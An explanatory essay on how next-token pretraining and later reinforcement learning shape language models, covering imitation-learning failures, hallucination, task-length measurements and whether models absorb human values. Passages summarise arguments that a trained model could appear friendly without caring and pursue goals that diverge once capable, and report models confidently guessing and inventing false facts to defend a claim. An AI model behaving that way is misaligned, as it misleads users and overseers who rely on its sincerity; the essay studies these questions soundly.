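# Training on human-written text as a learning signal with no biological counterpart

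## Next-token training and the two biological processes it is compared with

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. People wrote most of that text, which includes web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, forum arguments and computer code. Before a model answers its first question from a user, it has guessed the next small piece of human-written text trillions of times. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from this. Some think it takes on human concepts, and to some degree human values, because the writing is full of both. Others think it gains only the ability to write as anyone, including cruel or dishonest people, and that this ability determines very little about what a more powerful system would try to do.

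Much of the argument relies on comparing next-token training with two biological processes, natural selection and childhood. Natural selection shaped humans, but they did not end up wanting what it rewarded. Childhood also shapes people, and most grow up with something like the values of those around them. Neither process works much like next-token prediction, so this section first explains how all three work.

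### The training signal

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software cuts all text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several (*lower* might become *low* and *er*). Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, which gives the probability that each token comes next. Next-token prediction is the task of getting those probabilities right. To generate text, software draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

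When a language model generates text, it builds on its own earlier predictions, but in training it always works from the true preceding text. Take the phrase "So long and thanks for all". The model receives "So" and gives a probability to every possible next token; the right answer is "long". Whatever the model favoured, it makes its next prediction from "So long", and the one after that from "So long and". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, call this teacher forcing. Since the whole text exists beforehand, the hardware can compute the predictions at every position in parallel. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the answer. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a paper on the internal workings of these networks, the training task has stayed remarkably consistent across most major models.

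The training penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is

L = −log p(next token | text so far),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "She found a wallet on the train and". The model gives "kept" a probability of 0.6, "returned" 0.3 and "sold" 0.1. The writer's next word was "returned", so the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20 nats. If the writer had used "kept", the loss would have been 0.51 nats.

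To reduce the loss, the training software needs its gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each token's score increased. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, derives it. If s stands for the scores, the loss equals log(Σ exp(s)) minus the correct token's score. Differentiating this with respect to a token's score gives that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token was the correct one.

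| Next token | Probability | Observed | Gradient on the score | Probability after one full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| returned | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.59 |
| sold | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so "returned" rises and the other two fall. The last column shows what would happen if one step changed the scores by exactly the amounts in the fourth column, which would lower the loss to 0.53. Real steps are far smaller, and they change the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers it uses to compute the scores.

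Training on a single observed token corrects the model's predictions for every alternative at once, each in proportion to the probability the model gave it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that makes 100,000 corrections at every position in the text.

The corrections depend on how often people write something, not on whether it is good. If writers in the training data continue this sentence with "kept" 60% of the time, "returned" 30% and "sold" 10%, the model above already matches these frequencies and the corrections cancel out on average. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls this target the empirical next-token distribution, meaning how often each token follows a given text in the data. A model could in principle match it for short phrases by counting. But most long passages occur only once, so to predict new ones the model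 has to learn something more general about what people write and why.

Even the perfect model has an average loss of 0.90 nats here, because the writers themselves vary. That floor is the entropy of the data. Whatever loss lies above the floor is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

with p for the data and q for the model. If a model said 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the wallet example, its KL divergence from the data would be 0.157 nats; swap the two distributions and the figure is 0.120, so the order matters. Pretraining uses the order that makes the loss mass-covering, that is, very high for a model that gives almost no probability to something writers do in fact write.

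### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human-written text. Jurafsky and Martin describe one openly available collection, Dolma, which has three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedic material and social media. They warn that people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of such data, which matters if a model absorbs values from it.

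A base model has been through pretraining only. It continues documents, so it may treat a request as the start of a document and continue it instead of answering. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft reprints an early example in which someone asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which would be a reasonable continuation of a page of exercises.

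A base model can still act as a crude assistant if the text so far looks like a conversation with a helpful one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes an early version of this. Anthropic researchers put fourteen example conversations before the user's question, which made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. The paper compares the base model to an author who can write many characters. Each such character, or type of writer, is a persona.

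Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains the model to predict good responses to instructions, so the model is still copying text. Reinforcement learning follows. *Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, defines reinforcement learning as learning from experience and contrasts it with copying training data.

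In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Nathan Lambert points out in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* that this feedback applies to a whole response, while pretraining works token by token.

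Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the prediction of human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. It suits mathematics and code. A solution can earn the reward without resembling anything a person has written.

### Selection and reward

Natural selection has no counterpart to the correct next token. An organism carries thousands of gene variants, and its number of offspring is a single result for all of them together. Nothing in the process indicates which variant helped or what a better one would have been. Useful variants spread only because their carriers reproduce slightly more over many generations.

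Population geneticists can measure the information that selection puts into a population in bits, the same units as the loss. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define it as the KL divergence between the population as selection shapes it and the population as chance alone would have left it. If selection fixes the letter at n places in the DNA, it has stored 2n bits. They prove that the gain per generation has an upper limit that depends on the size of the population and how much fitness varies within it. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it can hold at most about six billion bits, and they think the real figure is probably far lower.

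Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement includes *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, which puts the rate for human ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. That number doesn't follow from the proved limit alone, because the limit grows with the population. But the contrast with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, hardly depends on the exact figure. For every batch of text, gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions or trillions of weights.

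An animal also learns within its own lifetime, partly from reward. When it acts, the result is better or worse than it expected, and the difference is a single number that concerns only the action it took. A bird that eats a bitter berry learns to avoid that kind of berry but learns nothing about the other kinds it could have eaten.

The wallet example shows how much weaker this signal is. Suppose the model chooses a word itself and receives a reward of 1 for "returned" and 0 for anything else. Under the simplest learning rule, the scores change only when it chooses "returned", which happens three times in ten, and they then change just as they did in the table. The average change is therefore 0.3 times the change from the written answer. If the model gave the right word one chance in 100,000, it would learn 100,000 times more slowly from reward than from text. However, reward can work where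 nobody has written the answer down.

Reward is not the only signal a brain receives, and whether brains also learn by predicting what comes next is a matter of dispute.

### What each comparison is meant to show

The best-known statement of the inference from evolution is *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Selection optimised human ancestors very strictly for one simple thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes through children or other relatives. Yet humans came to want food, sex, company and many other things that used to go along with fitness, rather than fitness itself, and they used contraception once they had it. Yudkowsky infers that an AI trained hard on some objective may not want that objective either, and that the difference may show only when the system becomes far more capable.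 He adds a reason to expect this again. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but it has no error to correct when a goal merely happens to fit the objective in every training situation. He grants that human evolution is a single case, but gives it great weight because it is the only one in which an optimisation process has produced general intelligence.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this compares the wrong things. Evolution adjusts genes, and each brain then does its own learning from the start. At roughly two updates a second for twenty years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection takes one step. On this account, a modern person who uses contraception is a fresh training run on different data, rather than an ancestral human in new surroundings. Pope argues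 from how the two processes work and offers no experimental evidence. His argument does seem to undermine contraception as an example of a trained system going wrong in a new environment, but it leaves intact the more basic point that optimising for something need not produce a mind that wants it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model for a task is closer to breeding animals for a chosen trait than to natural selection.

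If learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, the outlook seems more hopeful. People aren't born with the manners, loyalties and moral standards of their society, but most acquire roughly those as they grow up, largely from what others say and do. A language model learns from a large record of what people say. Pope takes this side in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing in part that training on human-written text makes models more like humans. Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than transistors, gradient descent or network design.

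One reader replied to Viteri's essay that a rock raised by a loving family learns nothing. An environment can teach only if something turns situations into losses or rewards. Children are born with a mechanism that does this, including some concern for what other people think of them, because natural selection built it, whereas a language model has the loss its developers chose. The childhood comparison therefore also assumes that predicting human text does for a model some of what inborn drives do for a child.

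Yudkowsky and Soares reject that premise. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they accept that such training makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but say "this doesn't help much". They also argue that the difference in bandwidth counts against the optimists. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous, so genes that made people really care about honesty and friendship were a compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so, they argue, real care is less necessary to produce the same appearance. In their view, a model can predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

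The drunkenness example shows that a predictor need not acquire the trait it predicts. Whether it sometimes does is an empirical question, and the impressions of people who work with language models are some evidence. Marks and his co-authors call language-model training "quite unlike biological evolution or human learning". They also say that, in their experience, assistants such as Anthropic's Claude are "shockingly human-like" and often appear to express frustration when a task goes badly, though nobody explicitly trained them to.

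## Imitation learning and its known failures, from 1989

Imitation learning trains a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a model to recorded pairs of situations and actions. Pretraining is behaviour cloning on text, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Roboticists found several ways that cloning fails long before anyone trained a large language model. Some of those failures also appeared in language models, while others mattered less than the theory suggested.

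### Learning to steer

ALVINN was a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a modified Chevy van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), learned from simulated road images that software had labeled with the correct steering direction, although people often say it learned from a human driver. The network then drove the van along a wooded path at up to 3.5 miles per hour. If it had trained on simulated roads that curved less than the real one, it steered badly on sharp bends.

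Training on human driving came a year later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990). While a person drove, the network learned to predict their steering from the camera image. After less than five minutes of training, it could steer the van by itself.

The main difficulty, Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, is that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. The van would eventually drift to one side, giving the network a view it had not been trained on. To address this, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in 25-centimetre steps, and changed the steering direction so that it would bring the van back. This turned each image into 15 examples. He also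 kept a store of 200 varied scenes, because a long straight stretch could make the network forget how to take a curve.

This worked because simple geometry gives the right steering direction for a van half a metre off course. No such formula gives what a good writer would put next after a paragraph has gone wrong.

### Why small errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how expensive the missing recoveries can be. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs 1 if it goes badly and 0 if it goes well. The clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. Until its first mistake the clone has been in exactly those situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε. After that mistake nothing is guaranteed. The clone may be somewhere the expert never went,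 and it may do badly at every remaining step. A mistake at step 1 can spoil T steps, a mistake at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra cost is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The average number of spoiled steps can grow with the square of T, the number of steps in the task. With one mistake per thousand steps, a 100-step task could have about 5 spoiled steps on average, and a 200-step task about 20. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

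The following year Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the steps. A mixture of the expert's policy and the current learner's policy chooses the actions, and the system records the situations that come up. The expert then labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The learner trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats.

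The error rate ε is now measured on situations that the learner itself gets into, so it makes about εT mistakes over T steps. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u of added loss, the total loss is about uεT, which grows only in proportion to T. Where one mistake is fatal, as on a cliff road, u can be as large as T, and the total can again grow with the square of T. In practice, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

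Applying DAgger directly to pretraining would need people to read what a model had written so far and supply the next word, which they could not do for trillions of tokens.

### Exposure bias

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2015 paper by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook, described the same problem in text and called it exposure bias. Teacher forcing gives a model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Ranzato and his colleagues began with ordinary cross-entropy training, then let the model write more and more of the end of each passage itself, rewarding it according to how closely the result resembled a human reference.

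Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google tried a method without DAgger's expert in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). At each position during training, the model was randomly given either the true previous token or one of its own, and its own were used more often as training went on. This improved image captions, but there was no expert to supply a suitable next word when the model's token differed from the original. If the writer's sentence is "She gave the wallet back" and the model's own second word is "returned", the training targets that follow are still "the wallet back", so the model learns to write "She returned the wallet back". Ferenc Huszár pointed out the same year that the method can favour a wrong model even with unlimited data.

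Exposure bias proved milder than these papers suggested, at least for ordinary prose. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), Tianxing He and colleagues compared what language models wrote after human-written openings with what they wrote after model-written and deliberately damaged ones. The damage did not keep growing, and the models tended to return to normal text. One likely reason is that the web is full of typos, false starts, bad arguments and people correcting one another. Models trained on it see many examples of text going wrong and recovering, roughly as Pomerleau's shifted images gave the van examples of recovering from steering errors.

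### Mistaking a sign for a cause

A clone can also match the expert's actions for the wrong reasons, which Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to look for pedestrians instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

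The expert's previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. Drivers mostly go on doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a clone that repeats the last action scores well on recordings. When de Haan and his co-authors added the previous action to the clones' inputs, the clones performed worse in several simulated tasks and Atari games. To fix this, they worked out which inputs really mattered, either by letting candidate clones act or by asking the expert about selected situations.

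Early language models had a similar problem. Ari Holtzman and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that each time a model repeated a phrase, it assigned a higher probability to repeating it again, and the output could end in a loop. A line that has already appeared three times in human writing may well be a chorus, but the model may continue the same pattern when the repetition in its own output began by accident.

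Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind gave a more general account in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). For example, an expert might know which of two closed boxes contains a prize and always open that one. A clone learns from recordings of this expert but cannot see where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. If it picks the left box and treats that choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left, because in the recordings the prize was always in the box the expert chose. The real chance is still one half, because the clone chose at random. Ortega and his co-authors call this error self-delusion.

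The mathematical remedy is for the learner to treat its own actions as interventions, which change what happens next but are not evidence of how the world already was. Training on fixed recordings can't teach this by itself. The learner needs corrections that depend on what it did, as in DAgger.

When a person writes that a number is prime, they have usually checked, so the sentences that follow usually support the claim. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a model makes such a claim without checking. GPT-4 and an earlier ChatGPT model often began with a wrong yes or no and then invented false facts to justify it, such as factors that a number doesn't have. When asked about those false facts separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as wrong and ChatGPT recognised 67%. So the models often had the knowledge to catch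 the error, but they kept supporting the claim as a person who had checked it would.

### Confident guessing

Self-delusion begins when a model guesses, and pretraining encourages guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. A model may have to complete the sentence "Her birthday is" for a woman whose birthday it never learned. If every day is equally likely, the best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects the uncertainty. But the software then draws one date, and the completed sentence states that date without qualification and is wrong 364 times in 365.

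People who start a sentence stating someone's birthday nearly always know the date, and people who don't know it don't write about it. The model therefore learns to state such facts confidently without always learning the facts themselves. When it hasn't learned one, it would do better to say that it doesn't know. The TruthfulQA test measures a different problem, in which models copy writers who are themselves mistaken.

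Kalai et al. derive a lower limit on the error rate from this. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training data indicates how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model that predicts well should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system that always declined to answer would avoid these errors, but it would predict human text badly.

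"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) attributes models' continued guessing to later training and testing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. The paper proposes that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

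### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that token-by-token generation could not be made reliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a one in 23,000 chance.

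The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that their rate doesn't fall, and that no error can ever be undone. The last assumption affects the result most, and it is also the worst case behind Ross and Bagnell's bound. If the model instead has a 20% chance per step of repairing an error, then in the long run it spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20) of its steps, or just under 5%, with an unrepaired error. About 95% of outputs are then sound when they end, whether they run to 100 steps or 1,000. Only 37% of the 100-step outputs had no errors along the way, but most users would not mind errors that had been repaired.

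Whether a model can repair an error depends on the task. It can rewrite a program that fails its tests or correct a wrong line of algebra, but it may have no way to undo deleting the only copy of a file or emailing the wrong person. Those are the unrecoverable errors LeCun describes, as are mistakes the model cannot detect.

Current models also write far more than his formula would seem to allow. On Artificial Analysis's general test of ability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produces about 173,000 tokens per task (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). To get even half of such tasks right without repairing its errors, a model could make only one error in about 250,000 tokens. Either the error rate has become tiny or models repair their errors, and both contradict the claim that the method could not be fixed.

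### When cloning escapes the square, and when it fails anyway

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate ε as given and calculate how much harm it could do. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra asked what error rate training would actually produce, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied the log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss added up over a whole demonstration. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the chance of the clone departing from the expert anywhere in a run is at most roughly

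log(N)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and N is the number of different policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner could represent. The length T does not appear. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so ε itself shrinks as T grows. The expected cost is at most T times this chance, which is linear. If a failed run costs the same however long it is, as with a proof that is simply right or wrong, the bound doesn't grow with length at all.

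The learner must meet two conditions. First, it must use one set of weights for every step, as language models do, because a separate rule for each step would make log(N) grow with T and make the error grow with T² again. Second, it must be able to represent the expert's policy. Language models less clearly meet this condition, because human writers act on things they have seen and the model has not. Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues, including Foster and Block, showed in 2025 that when a model cannot represent its target, next-token training amplifies errors as the text gets longer.

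These results all concern a clone that predicts well on true text but makes errors when it continues from its own output. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan found a task where the clone fails to predict well even on true text. The model receives a shuffled list of links that form a star, with several arms extending from a central point, and the name of the point at the tip of one arm. It must write out the path from the centre to that tip. The only hard step is the first, choosing the right arm, which requires looking ahead or tracing back from the goal.

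Teacher forcing shows the model the true first point on the path during training, so the model can find every later point by looking up the next link, without considering the goal. It learns this shortcut quickly, and the shortcut removes the signal that could have taught it to plan. In use, it picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly, so with five arms it is right about one time in five, even on examples just like those it trained on. Training the same networks to write the path backwards from the goal solved the problem, because each step is then an easy lookup.

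This is a stronger objection to pretraining than exposure bias, because the model never learns the skill. But it applies to text that leaves out the thinking that produced it. A model that can write notes before it answers could trace the arm backwards in them, if its training had taught it to.

### Task length in late 2026

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR puts GPT-2, a base model from 2019, at 2 seconds, and GPT-4, from 2023, at about 4 minutes. The leading models had reached about an hour by March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant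 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to the test. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

The exact hours are uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for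 AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's data also allow a rough test of LeCun's formula. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which they succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February 2026 figures were about 1 hour for 80% success and 14.5 hours for 50%, a ratio of about one to fourteen. Failures seem to depend much more on the particular task than on a constant chance of error per minute.

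According to METR, the horizon was already doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and for most of that time labs relied mainly on larger pretraining runs followed by fairly light post-training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. This training resembles DAgger in that the model practices on its own outputs, including its mistakes. But an automatic check replaces the expert, so the model learns only whether its result was right, not what to do instead.

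Timing alone is weak evidence, since labs were also improving pretraining. But the acceleration is clearest in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy to build, and models do less well where such checks are hard to build. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 and 41 times too long.

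Pretraining seems to have solved much of the original cloning problem, since models rarely fail after one odd sentence. Long tasks needed more, and reinforcement learning probably provided much of it by training models to check and repair their work.

### Guessing rates in late 2026

Guessing has not declined as steadily. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, much as Kalai and his co-authors recommended. When the firm introduced the test, only four of 40 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder version.

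The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In October the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), although only one model answered more of the questions correctly.

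A model can have a high rate and still know a lot. The October scores imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered 58% correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. Someone who can't check the answers might well prefer Carbon.

All these models began with next-token prediction, so pretraining alone can't explain a range from 4% to 59%. Pretraining does seem to supply much of the information a model needs to hold back. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match worse. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reward for using that information to hold back. The companies have not published enough about their training to show what Google did differently.

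## Human concepts learned from prediction, and whether values come with them, from 2018

Suppose a story begins "Maya promised Tom she would tell nobody. By Friday the whole office knew. When Tom saw her, he felt", and the next word is "betrayed". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow "he felt" might give "betrayed" a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9 nats. A model that can recognise a broken promise might give it 20%, for a loss of 1.6 nats. Probably nobody has written this exact story before, so the second model can't have made its prediction by counting which words followed it. It needs something that functions like the concept of a promise, including the fact that Tom was relying on Maya and that people resent being let down.

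The same concept helps the model predict whether Maya apologises and whether Tom confides in her again. It also helps the model predict the text of contracts, wedding speeches and court judgments. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning the distinctions people draw, to the extent that those distinctions affect what people write, and it rewards learning how a swindler thinks about promises just as much.

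In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its internal units came to track whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed, although nobody had labelled any reviews for the training.

### What people expected before GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before large language models, many people who worried about advanced AI thought that telling a machine what humans value would be a central difficulty. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. They wish for her to be further from its centre, and a wish-granting machine throws her out. The person hadn't specified that she should survive unhurt, or anything else they took for granted. Yudkowsky concluded that no short instruction could contain all the judgements a person would make about an outcome.

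MIRI called this the value identification problem. Soares illustrated it in a 2017 talk with the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that people are unlikely to write down a good specification of values just by thinking hard, since even small errors can have bad results. It considers having a machine learn the specification from human behaviour instead. Soares expected that to be difficult too, and wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

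Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) collects many of these statements. Barnett suspects that MIRI's writers thought the problem was so hard partly because they expected machines to understand ordinary language only shortly before matching people at everything else. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that language ability like GPT-3's would arrive so early.

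However, MIRI's 2017 technical agenda had already distinguished understanding a goal from having it. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't turn against contraception. According to the agenda, a system could likewise work out what its designers intended without being motivated to pursue it.

### Matching human moral ratings

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an early large test of moral knowledge, the ETHICS benchmark, in 2020. It contains more than 130,000 short examples labelled by people, many of which ask whether something a narrator did was clearly wrong. They wrote that language models of the time had a promising but incomplete ability to predict such judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi, a later model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, handled small changes of context better.

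GPT-3.5 did well without any such specialised training. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared its ratings with human averages on 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* describes the prompt as an instruction, four worked examples drawn from a set of sixteen, and the scenario to be rated. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kurt Gray, one of the psychologists involved, told Axios in *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that he had at first assumed experiments on a model would be "off limits".

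Some of these scenarios, or very similar ones, may have been in the training data. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, therefore changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios to change their meaning greatly. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave four models the same task.

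| Original action | Changed to | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Closed the elevator on an elderly neighbour | … on an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

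The changes moved human ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Every model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the changed items.

Those high correlations are also less impressive than they look. The human averages for the 30 original actions fall into two clusters, one from −3.5 to −2.0 and one from 2.4 to 3.4. A rater who gave every good act one score and every bad act another would correlate with the human averages at 0.99. So on these items the models had shown only that they could tell clearly bad acts, such as whipping a pony, from clearly good ones, such as rescuing a kitten. The full set of 464 scenarios includes milder acts, so the original correlation of 0.95 is probably somewhat stronger evidence.

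Part of the gap on the changed items may arise because some of them are strange. People disagreed widely about painting a neighbour's dog or rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models match people better on scenarios that people find clear. But freeing rightfully convicted prisoners is a clear scenario, and GPT-4o-mini apparently missed the word "rightfully" and rated the familiar version of the sentence instead.

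### Harder tests of newer models

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. Several studies have since tested stronger models, but with different methods, so they don't settle whether current models would still make the prisoners mistake.

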